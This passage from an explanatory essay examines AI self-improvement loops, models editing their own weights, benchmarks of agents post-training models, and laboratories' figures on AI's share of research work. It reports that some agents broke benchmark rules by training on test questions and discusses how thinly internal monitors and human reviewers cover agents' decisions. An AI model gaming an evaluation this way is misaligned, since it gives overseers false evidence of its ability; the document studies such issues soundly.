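where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose no training document gives the height of a certain footbridge. A model could rewrite its documents a thousand times without learning the height. It could guess, but it would have no way of telling which guess was right. Without outside information or a good filter, repeated rewriting can even lose facts, as the experiments on model collapse showed.

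The objection is correct about facts of this kind, but it is much weaker as a limit on skill. The number 8,051 completely determines its two prime factors, yet most people who read it don't know them. They can find them by trying possibilities and checking each by multiplication, which gives 83 × 97. They can then answer a question they could not answer before, without any new information about the world. In the same way, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and programs became better players by computing what follows from the rules.

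A language model can gain from search too. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in ten attempts. The chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts is correct is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

If software can recognise which of a model's attempts are correct, training the model on those attempts makes it more likely to succeed first time. The DeepMind loop worked this way. Such a loop levels off when the problems stay the same, probably because the model soon solves most of those within its reach and hardly ever finds a correct solution to the rest.

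Outside checks differ in how much information they add. Checking against an answer written by a person passes on a little of that person's knowledge, but a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. The 5.3 million verdicts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, not counting the reward for format, carried at most 0.7 megabytes, less than many photographs. The questions also supplied information, but it seems likely that most of the improvement came from developing abilities the base model already had. Running a program supplies the result of a computation that nobody needs to know in advance. A laboratory measurement can add more, including information about the world that was in none of the model's data.

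A recent experiment at Tel Aviv University and Stanford supports both sides of the argument. UA.News' *Researchers develop method for training AI without human data*, which relays a Jerusalem Post report, describes two models that trained each other without outside data. One generated sequences of symbols and made them harder as training went on, while the other learned to predict the next symbol. The second model's skill carried over to text, images, music, code and DNA sequences, and its predictions improved with more computing power. But the researchers stress that a model still needs relevant data to learn facts about real things.

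### Loops with outside feedback in 2025

The DeepMind loop depended on a supply of problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the problems as well. Each problem consisted of a short program, an input and the program's output. The model received two of these and had to work out the third. Software ran the program to obtain or check the answer, so nobody had to supply one.

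The same model wrote and solved the tasks, and earned a reward for both. A correct solution earned 1. The basic reward for writing a task depended on how often the model solved it over several attempts:

Reward for a task = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0% or 100%

If the model attempted each task eight times, a task it solved once would earn 0.875, one it solved six times would earn 0.25, and one it always or never solved would earn nothing. The rule keeps the tasks close to the limit of the model's ability, and they can become harder as the model improves. Earlier loops stopped partly because their set of problems was fixed, and this rule removes that constraint.

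Three coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, across tests of mathematics and programming. The method also did slightly better on average than earlier ones that used tens of thousands of problems selected by people. These figures compare the models before and after training, so they do not by themselves show how long the gains would continue.

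The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the additional training. The models had already learned to program from a very large corpus, and people chose the types of task, the programming language and the reward rule. The check only compared outputs, so it would not flag the disturbing passages that a version based on Llama 3.1 sometimes produced in its reasoning.

A month later, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced SEAL, a system meant to improve how a model teaches itself. The system gives a model a passage and has it write a list of things that follow from the text. A copy of the model trains on this list and then answers questions without seeing the passage. If the copy does better, the system trains the model to write more lists like that one. This raised the share of correct answers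 from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the finished model's lists worked better as training material than those written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

SEAL comes closer to being recursive than the earlier loops, because it trains a model to get better at producing good training. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a small model chose its own training settings and ways of varying the examples. These choices led to a correct answer 20% of the time before the model had practised making them, and 72.5% of the time afterwards. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. Settings designed by people still did better.

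The loop took its passages, questions and correct answers from outside. Zweiger and colleagues see this as a strength, and argue that a model that judges itself can improve only as far as its current ability to judge allows. The Meta experiment suggests that this limit is a little too strict, because the model's ability to judge also improved, though slowly.

*STABLE* (2025) reports that successive SEAL updates can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. It proposes a gate that tests each update for this damage, then accepts, weakens or rejects it. An auditor should repeat the tests from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, because a model could improve on the newest material in every round and still be no better overall.

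Training loops with a fixed check had meanwhile become much longer. Measured by the number of graded answers, R1-Zero's training was roughly seven times as long as DeepMind's three rounds in mathematics, and it brought much larger gains. But the kind of goal was still fixed within each run.

### Models that edit weights directly

In all of these loops, ordinary training software changed the weights. In November 2026, two groups reported that a language model could choose the changes itself by examining the weights and writing code to alter them.

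The first report, a blog post from MIT, describes a strong model editing a weak one. According to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit cured the small model's tendency to repeat itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely had this problem. The repair is impressive, but Astra itself was no better afterwards.

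In the second report, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model edited itself. It was an open model from the Qwen3.5 family with 27 billion weights. In each session it received its graded answers to practice math problems and could inspect and change a copy of its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems. The researchers blocked the usual training methods. Their software tested each edit once, on problems the model had not been able to use, before the model decided whether to submit it.

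Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. Another added 4.0 points, and the third added 0.5, too little to rule out chance.

Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, so the 6.6-point gain came from a single session and includes nothing from earlier edits. They write that the model "keeps getting better" over the sessions, but the line on their chart rises only because it shows the most recently submitted edit, and the three submitted edits happened to come in order of increasing gain. Three independent attempts would come in that order by chance one time in six. The improved model also produced nothing for the next round, unlike the model in the DeepMind experiment.

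Much of the gain probably came from getting the model to finish answers it could already work out. The best edit added the same small amount to one setting in many of the model's layers, and afterwards fewer answers reached the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, about 80% of its practice answers were cut off, but 96% of those it finished were correct.

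The model could also partly repair damage to a copy of itself. The researchers overwrote a few rows of the copy's weights with random numbers, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model located the fault without being told where it was and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It had the advantage, though, of reasoning with its own weights intact.

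Of the smaller models in the family, the one with two billion weights made no edit, and those with four and nine billion made random changes that left them unable to solve any problems. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability emerges with size, but only one model in one family succeeded. The paper had not gone through peer review, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

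To find out whether direct editing can form a loop, researchers would have to let the edited model run the next editing session and see whether it finds a further improvement, or finds improvements more often than the original model does. Fan and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

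## Testing whether an AI agent can run a training job

In most of the loops described so far, people wrote the software that collected the answers, started the training and saved the improved model. The next test is whether an AI agent can do this work: find data, write and run the training code, fix whatever goes wrong and deliver a better model.

An auditor should first write down what the agent had at the start. If people supplied the data, a working script or advice on method, the agent did not do that part of the job. The auditor should also note how much computing power the agent could use, whether it could run the final test before finishing, and which models the researchers compared its result with.

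### Tests before 2026

By early 2024, researchers could already test part of this work with MLAgentBench, a set of 13 machine-learning tasks released in October 2023. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *PostTrainBench* that for each task, the agent received a dataset and a description and had to develop or improve a model on its own. A successful agent wrote and ran training code, but people had already found the data.

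The test also doesn't show that agents did such work in real development, and Meta's account of training Llama 3 at about that time doesn't mention any agents doing it.

A later test, MLE-bench, used 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. By 2025, agents with elaborate supporting software had reached medal standard in up to 47% of them. That is a strong result, but each Kaggle competition provides the data and defines how success is measured. Turning a base model into a useful assistant involves many more open choices, and according to Rank and colleagues, no existing benchmark tested whether agents could make them.

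### Ten hours, one chip and no starter code

PostTrainBench, which Rank and colleagues released in March 2026, gives an agent a base model and one test on which to improve the model's score. The agent has internet access and ten hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, but gets no training code, data or recommended settings. It is instructed never to ask the user for help.

The four small base models, from three developers, are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. Each agent trains each base model separately for each of seven tests, for a total of 28 jobs. The researchers ran the strongest agents three times on every job and the others once. Renting the chip cost up to about $30 per job.

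The agent is not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring script or fine-tune any other model. It may run the scoring script during the ten hours to see how well an attempt worked.

The best agent combined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, the company's software that lets a model use a computer's command line. The table gives average scores across the four base models, in percent.

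| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Makers' tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
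| Health advice (easier part of HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool, with exactly the right values. An AI judge scored the writing and the health advice, and software checked the rest.

### One run from start to finish

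Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one job, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. In that test, a model must write short Python functions that match a written description.

The agent wrote itself a list of seven tasks, checked the clock and the chip, and tried the base model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for a public set of coding examples and wrote a training script that used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The script filtered out any example that defined a function with the same name as one in the test, using a list of more than 70 forbidden names.

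The agent's first attempt failed. It started two passes through 203,178 examples, and the job was 38% complete after 5 hours and 43 minutes. Then the command hit a time limit and stopped. The full job would have taken almost 15 hours, which was more than the ten allowed. An experienced engineer would probably have noticed this from the speed of the first few minutes.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the number processed at a time. This time the training finished, but the scoring software could not load the model because a settings file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and that the software needed a file describing how to prepare them, and downloaded that file from the original model. The trained model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

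The agent ran the training once more, with two passes through 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The whole job took 104 steps over 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus 4.5 fees.

The agent worked without human intervention and recovered from two quite different problems. A better prompt could not have produced most of the gain, since Gemma solved only 0.5% of the problems when it had examples in the prompt. But the agent spent more than half of the time on a job that could not succeed, and it trained the final model on about 15% of the examples it had first planned to use.

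*EvoMaster* (2026) describes a similar recovery by another system, which trained the same base model for GPQA. The agent read the scoring code and looked elsewhere for multiple-choice questions. Its first trained model scored zero, and a small trial evaluation showed that the model was behaving wrongly, so the agent changed the format of the training examples and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. After 50 recorded steps, it delivered a model that scored 30.13%. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, and the standard error was 2.17 points, so the model probably did a little better than chance. The developers chose this run because it illustrates their method well, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

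### How much of the gap the agents closed

The makers' tuned versions averaged 51.1% and the untouched base models 7.5%. Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%, so the share of the gap it closed was

(23.2 − 7.5) ÷ (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 36%.

The averages are weighted. For each test,

Weight = 1 ÷ (tuned version's score − base model's score),

and the researchers then scale the seven weights so that they add up to 1. In competition mathematics, the makers' own tuning added only 27.5 points, against 83.5 in function calling. A point gained in competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much. Rank and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to harder tests. It also has a convenient consequence, which is that the 36% equals the plain average of the shares of the gap that the agent closed on the seven tests. Those shares range from 9% for creative writing to 89% for function calling.

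The result looks much weaker when the comparison starts from base models with a few worked examples in the prompt. These averaged 18.1% without any training at all, so the agent closed only

(23.2 − 18.1) ÷ (51.1 − 18.1) ≈ 15%

of the remaining gap.

The two figures differ because an untouched base model often loses marks for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. For example, it may work out the right option in a science question but not state it in the form the scoring software expects. This is why the base models averaged only 8.5% in science, far below random guessing. Adding a few examples to the prompt shows the model the expected form and raises the science average to 22.6%. Training can also teach the model this form. The 36% figure includes all such improvements as the agent's achievement, while the 15% figure excludes those that a better prompt could have produced.

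Function calling is the exception, since examples in the prompt hardly helped and training helped enormously. With the tests weighted as published, the agent's total lead over the prompted base models is 5.1 points, and function calling alone contributes 5.5. So on the other six tests combined, the models that Opus 4.6 had trained for up to ten hours did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples in the prompt.

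Both baselines are valid. The 36% matters to someone who wants a model that works without examples, while the 15% is more useful for judging whether the agent added ability.

### Where agents beat the official model

In a few jobs, an agent trained a model to a higher score than the version tuned by the model's developer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's tuned version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, against 84% for the official release, even though its developer, Hugging Face, had specifically trained that release to use tools.

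The third case is less convincing. An agent's version of Gemma scored 33% on GPQA and Google's scored 31%, which Rank and colleagues call a substantial gain. On 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference could easily be chance.

The agents had far less computing power than the models' makers, whose post-training can take thousands of chip-hours. But the agent only had to improve one score, with no penalty if the model became worse at everything else, while Google had to produce a model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests. Function calling suits the agent's approach well because the model has an exact format to learn and software can immediately check whether a request is correct. This lets the agent measure every attempt, and an agent that can do that will usually find ways to raise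 the score.

Some agents broke the rules, for example by training on test questions. The agent behind the 89% result did this on function calling with three of the four base models. When an AI judge flagged a run, the researchers replaced its score with that of the untouched base model, so a low average can reflect disqualified runs as well as poor training.

### Familiar recipes

The agents could use any training method, and all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, always after an initial round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents spent most of their time revising one script, changing the data, the format and the settings, and one script reached a tenth version.

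Sometimes the agent also wrote training examples. For the health test, Opus 4.5 made up questions, such as one from a person with several days of headaches, and answered them. When an agent does this, some of the improvement comes from distilling a much larger model, and the auditor should record the agent's contribution under training data as well as operation.

More time did not always help. After one hour, agents had reached about 10% to 12% on average. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and many agents finished long before the deadline. When the researchers allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Many seem to have run out of things to try or treated the job as finished too early.

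Rank and colleagues expected agents to score around 30% fairly easily, by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought getting close to 50% would probably require distillation from stronger models, more reinforcement learning or new methods.

### Human experience built into the tools

The same model can do much better or worse depending on the software around it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own command-line software, and 7.7% in OpenCode, an alternative that works with models from many companies. The OpenCode figure comes from a single run and is barely above the score of an untouched base model. People wrote both programs, so a PostTrainBench score measures a model and human engineering together.

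*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) took this further by giving agents tools based on the habits of experienced engineers. The tools prescribe one training framework and require a small trial before any full run, which might have prevented Opus 4.5 from losing six hours. They also make the agent check how the test presents its questions before it prepares any data. After each attempt, the agent must read 15 random answers, decide whether the data, the training or the answer format caused the main faults, and log its conclusion.

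With these tools, the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 23.21% to 26.94%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent in this test, it rose from 12.13% to 19.58%. The weaker model may have gained more because the stronger one had already learned some of what the written advice covers.

The 3.7-point gain for GPT-5.4 is uncertain because the baseline, its score without the tools, differed by three points between the two laboratories. Rank and colleagues had measured that baseline at 20.2% in the same software, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. Yu and colleagues used a different chip, the H20, which may explain part of the difference.

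Their test of which tools mattered raises the same doubt. On one base model, an agent with the full set of tools scored 32.6%, and an agent with none scored 26.7%. Removing only the training tools lowered the score to 20.2%, and removing only the evaluation tools lowered it to 24.0%, both worse than having no tools at all. Perhaps the tools depend on one another and an incomplete set hurts performance, or perhaps the scores vary a lot.

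The failure counts are easier to interpret. Without the evaluation tools, 22.8% of evaluation commands failed, compared with 7.6% with them. Much of running a training job is keeping track of which model is in which folder and calling the right script correctly, and agents still made many mistakes of this kind.

### Searching more widely

*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, addresses how narrowly the agents search. Its developers, at Alibaba and several Chinese research institutions, noticed that an agent usually settles on supervised fine-tuning immediately and then only adjusts the details. Agents also tend to change the data and the training settings together, so they can't tell which change made the difference.

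The system starts with a library of more than 300 research papers on training. A planning agent picks methods from the library that suit the task. A second agent proposes one change to the current procedure, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth compares the new model with its predecessor and notes what the change seems to have done. Because only one component changes at a time, the comparison works like a simple controlled experiment.

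All four agents used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The system averaged 39.02% on PostTrainBench, against 31.70% for the same model in Claude Code. It changed its training goal or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In tests on the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.77% to 32.51% without the planning stage, and to 34.22% when the system could change several components at once. These results support the idea that the agents in the original benchmark had stopped exploring too soon.

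People still supplied much of the direction. They collected and screened the papers, and the library covers seven subjects that closely match the seven tests. The developers acknowledge that an agent working on an unfamiliar kind of task would find less material relevant to it.

The way the system chooses its final model may also inflate its score. During the search, it repeatedly scores candidates on the benchmark and keeps the one with the highest score. If an agent trains ten models that would each solve 10% of competition problems on average, and tests each once on 30 problems, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one will score 20% or more by luck. The developers test the chosen model three more times and report the average, which removes much of this effect but does not help if the search has found a model that happens to suit these particular questions. The agents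 in the original benchmark could also query the scoring script, so the same concern applies to them, and it grows with the number of candidates an agent tries. Testing the final model on a second set of questions that the agent never sees would show whether the selection process had inflated its score.

### The leaderboard by late 2026

Scores rose quickly even without special training tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later. *TrainExplorer* also lists newer results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the earlier calculation can be repeated with them.

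| Agent | Score | Gap closed, from the base model | Gap closed, from the base model with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 66% | 55% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 72% | 63% |

The improvement no longer depends on function calling alone. Models trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 points higher than the prompted base models, and function calling accounted for 6.9 of those points. They averaged 64.0% in programming, not far below the official versions' 71.5%. They were still far behind in creative writing (26.4% against 70.2%) and competition mathematics (7.5% against 29.2%).

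*PostTrainBench* described full automation of post-training as out of reach "for now". That is still true in late 2026, but agents are much closer to it. The comparison has no result for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that repaired a smaller model's weights directly, so the best current agents may do better than the table shows.

The target is also fixed at the level of the official versions from 2025, whose makers might do better today with newer data and methods. An agent that reached 51% would have matched those 2025 results on seven separate scores, using a different specialised model for each.

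None of the agents in these tables used a model from early 2024, so PostTrainBench has no score for that period. Researchers could still run one of those older models through the benchmark, which would give a much better baseline than MLAgentBench, where the tasks were different and people supplied the data.

### Four rounds on a larger model

Small base models make a test affordable, but mistakes that cost a few dollars on one chip become expensive on a larger model. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes in more detail the system that Live Science covered, which trained a model with 30 billion weights. Each trial required weeks of training on H200 chips.

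In every round, several identical agents each took a fresh copy of a standard set of training software and tried to improve it in isolation. They kept no memory of earlier rounds. Another program collected their results into a fixed-format report, which a supervising agent used to rewrite the search plan for the next round. Because the starting software stayed the same, results could be compared across rounds.

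The developers had first tried specialised agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed work to one another, but found that this did not scale. TrainExplorer later got good results from specialised agents on much smaller models, so the best way to divide the work may depend on the length and cost of each trial.

After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a competition's public leaderboard, ranking eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The top score at the time was 0.87. The competitors were not necessarily the best-equipped teams, and by 2026 some may have had AI agents of their own. The ranking is still better evidence than a comparison with an unmodified base model, because the other entrants were trying to raise the same score.

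People had audited the training software before the agents received it. They had also written a set of rules, called a constitution, that the supervising agent had to follow and could not change. The agents chose the experiments within these limits. In the table used for Llama 3, the entry for the training procedure would read "AI agents, within human rules", and the entries for the goal and the basic software would still read "people".

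### From a score to a research question

Unlike these jobs, much of AI research doesn't start with a number to improve. A researcher may need to explain why a method works or find out whether a surprising result is real, and no script can return the correct answer.

Systems that attempt the whole research process have existed since 2024, when The AI Scientist produced complete papers, from the idea to the written text. But Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that found no system could yet complete the full cycle, from understanding earlier work to producing validated results. They also cite Anthropic's assessment that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped up particular tasks but did not automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

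Several models have come out since that assessment. In Anthropic's April 2026 safety project, agents designed their own experiments but worked to a human-written rubric, so the task was closer to PostTrainBench than to open-ended research. The laboratories' internal measures of such work need a separate check.

To test open-ended research fairly, an auditor could give an agent a question that human researchers have studied but not yet published on, so that the answer is not on the internet. Those researchers would then judge whether the agent's evidence supports its conclusion. It would help to mix in work by people without telling the judges which is which. They need to check the evidence because an agent can do all the engineering correctly and write a tidy report, but still run an experiment that doesn't answer the question.

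The training benchmarks give some reason to expect trouble here. Agents free to use any method nearly always chose the most familiar one, and TrainExplorer's agents didn't look much further until they had a library prepared by people. Good engineering and a good search of known methods can raise a score by a lot without showing whether an agent can recognise a new question worth asking or notice that it has misinterpreted its measurements.

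### Pre-training and the choice of goals

None of these tests covers pre-training at the scale of a leading model. The agents in PostTrainBench had ten chip-hours for each job. Meta used 7.7 million chip-hours, 770,000 times as many, to pre-train just the two smaller Llama 3 models. At that scale, the data no longer fits on one machine, thousands of chips have to work together, and hardware fails every few hours. When Opus 4.5 lost almost six hours to a job that could not finish, the wasted chip time cost at most about $17. A frontier laboratory could not let an agent learn its pre-training setup through repeated failures at pre-training scale.

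Agents have worked on pre-training on a small scale. In one 2025 benchmark, agents try to reproduce the changes people have made to speed up training of a model like GPT-2. Rank and colleagues report that the best agents recovered only 46% of the speedup, even with hints. Newer agents would presumably do better, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they can handle the problems of a large cluster.

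PostTrainBench also doesn't test whether an agent can choose goals. People picked the base models, the seven tests, the time limit and the formula for the average. The agent's instructions were to get the highest possible score, so sacrificing all of a model's other abilities for a few more points was acceptable. A team training a model for the public has to decide how much mathematical ability to give up for better health advice, which kinds of mistake are unacceptable, and when the model is good enough to release, but PostTrainBench leaves none of these decisions to the agent.

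## Reading the laboratories' figures on AI's share of the work

Small-scale tests such as PostTrainBench can't show how much AI contributes to a frontier training run. Most evidence about that comes from the companies that do the training. They choose what to count and when to publish it, and they have a commercial interest in making their models look useful. But nobody else has the records, so the figures are worth reading closely. How much each figure shows depends on what the company counted, who rated the work, what it was compared with, and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

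### Early 2024

The figures closest to January to March 2024 come from slightly later. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a percentage in the "low single digits" of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) before February 2025, when it released an early version of Claude Code. Google put AI's share of its new code at 25% in October 2024.

The two figures are only a few months apart, but one is at least five times the other. Google's engineers may have relied on AI more, or the companies may have counted differently. For instance, some code editors suggest the end of a line as an engineer types, and a company has to decide whether an accepted suggestion counts as AI's work. Anthropic's staff in this period copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their files. Code copied this way may have no record of who wrote it, and Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its system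 for tracing authorship, so "low single digits" could be an undercount.

Anthropic's other records also suggest that AI did little of the engineering in early 2024. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to the end of 2024 and began to climb only in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. The Claude model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, enough for a short function but not for a training job.

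### What a share of code measures

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. In April, Google had put AI's share of its new code at 75%.

Anthropic's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which engineers may run once and discard, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged for production use. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because the remaining lines include some generated by ordinary software and some that Claude wrote but the tracing system missed.

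In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, articles reported him as saying this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that claim, and its author believed the true share was lower. Differences over whether to count throwaway scripts could explain part of such a disagreement.

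A high share also doesn't mean that AI has replaced that much human work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the 2024 amount is 1, then roughly:

- Claude's code = 0.8 × 8 = 6.4
- All other code = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6

Engineers merged only 1 unit of code in 2024, so Claude can have replaced at most that much. Claude's other 5.4 units are additional. Some of that code was clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

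Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. Human review has become a bottleneck because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. But a model reviewing code may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself, just as AI judges can share a bias with the models they score.

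### Code and decisions

The share of code an AI writes doesn't measure its share of the decisions. For example, Meta's coding filter for Llama 3 kept only answers with full marks. That rule could have fitted on one line of a 1,000-line program, and an AI could have written the other 99.9% of the code without taking part in that decision.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, divided the work of frontier laboratories into 62 tasks and rated how much of each task AI typically does. According to the data-visualisation group Globaia, AI leads in the June 2026 ratings on writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs. People still choose what to work on, divide up the computing power and decide what to release, with AI helping them think. Epoch calls the ratings best guesses, but this division of work matches what the companies describe.

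Anthropic has tried to measure directly how well Claude makes smaller research decisions. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which was told how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

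These moments were chosen because the researcher's decision had been poor. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second would be preferred about 42% of the time, but nobody knows how common each kind is. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore stronger evidence that the models are improving than that they already make better choices than researchers. The models were also choosing the next step in an investigation that a person had started.

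### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates whole tasks instead of counting lines of code. Its best-known result is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, and the term needs explaining.

The index uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI does everything with no human involvement. In between, AI first assists, then collaborates, and at AL4 it leads. At that level, AI takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. For example, an engineer might ask for 10,000 pencil questions with checked solutions and look over the finished set.

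To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. One Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

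The share of work that Claude "leads" was below 1% in February 2026. Globaia puts it at 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, whereas a year earlier it had been only assisting on most of the work. None of the work reached AL5.

Anthropic's model, Claude, rated its own contribution, which is an obvious concern. The company compared a sample of Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. So Claude's ratings are no more erratic than a human rater's, and people find these levels hard to tell apart.

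But errors of a single level can change the 26% figure, because it depends entirely on the line between AL4 and the level below. Suppose Claude actually leads 20 tasks in every 100, and the rater places another six one level too high. The index would be 26%, even though every rating was within one level of the correct one. An auditor would want to know how often Claude rated tasks higher than staff did and how often lower, since the agreement rates don't show this.

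Such an error could change the 26% considerably, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from under 1% if the rater was about as generous each month, so the rise is more convincing than the level. The list of tasks also dates from July 2026. It may leave out work that people did in February but had dropped by July, and it probably includes some that the company took on only because agents could do it. An index based on February's tasks might have risen more slowly.

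The meaning of the 26% also depends on how the index weights the tasks. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Weighting by staff hours or computing power would give a different result, and a single category, such as choosing the next model's design, could matter more than many others combined.

Finally, approval by a person can involve very little scrutiny or a great deal. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. One automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. Another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, and staff also see the results of the tasks they assign. Still, no one could have followed more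 than a tiny fraction of the agents' decisions.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

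The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI set the target, chose the measurements and decided it had met the target, so the announcement is weak evidence, and the data published with it are more useful.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in researchers' sessions, and estimated each task's difficulty by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty. But in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention to correct or redirect the agent. OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering, so the few-day tasks in the definition of the intern probably need at least as much as these did.

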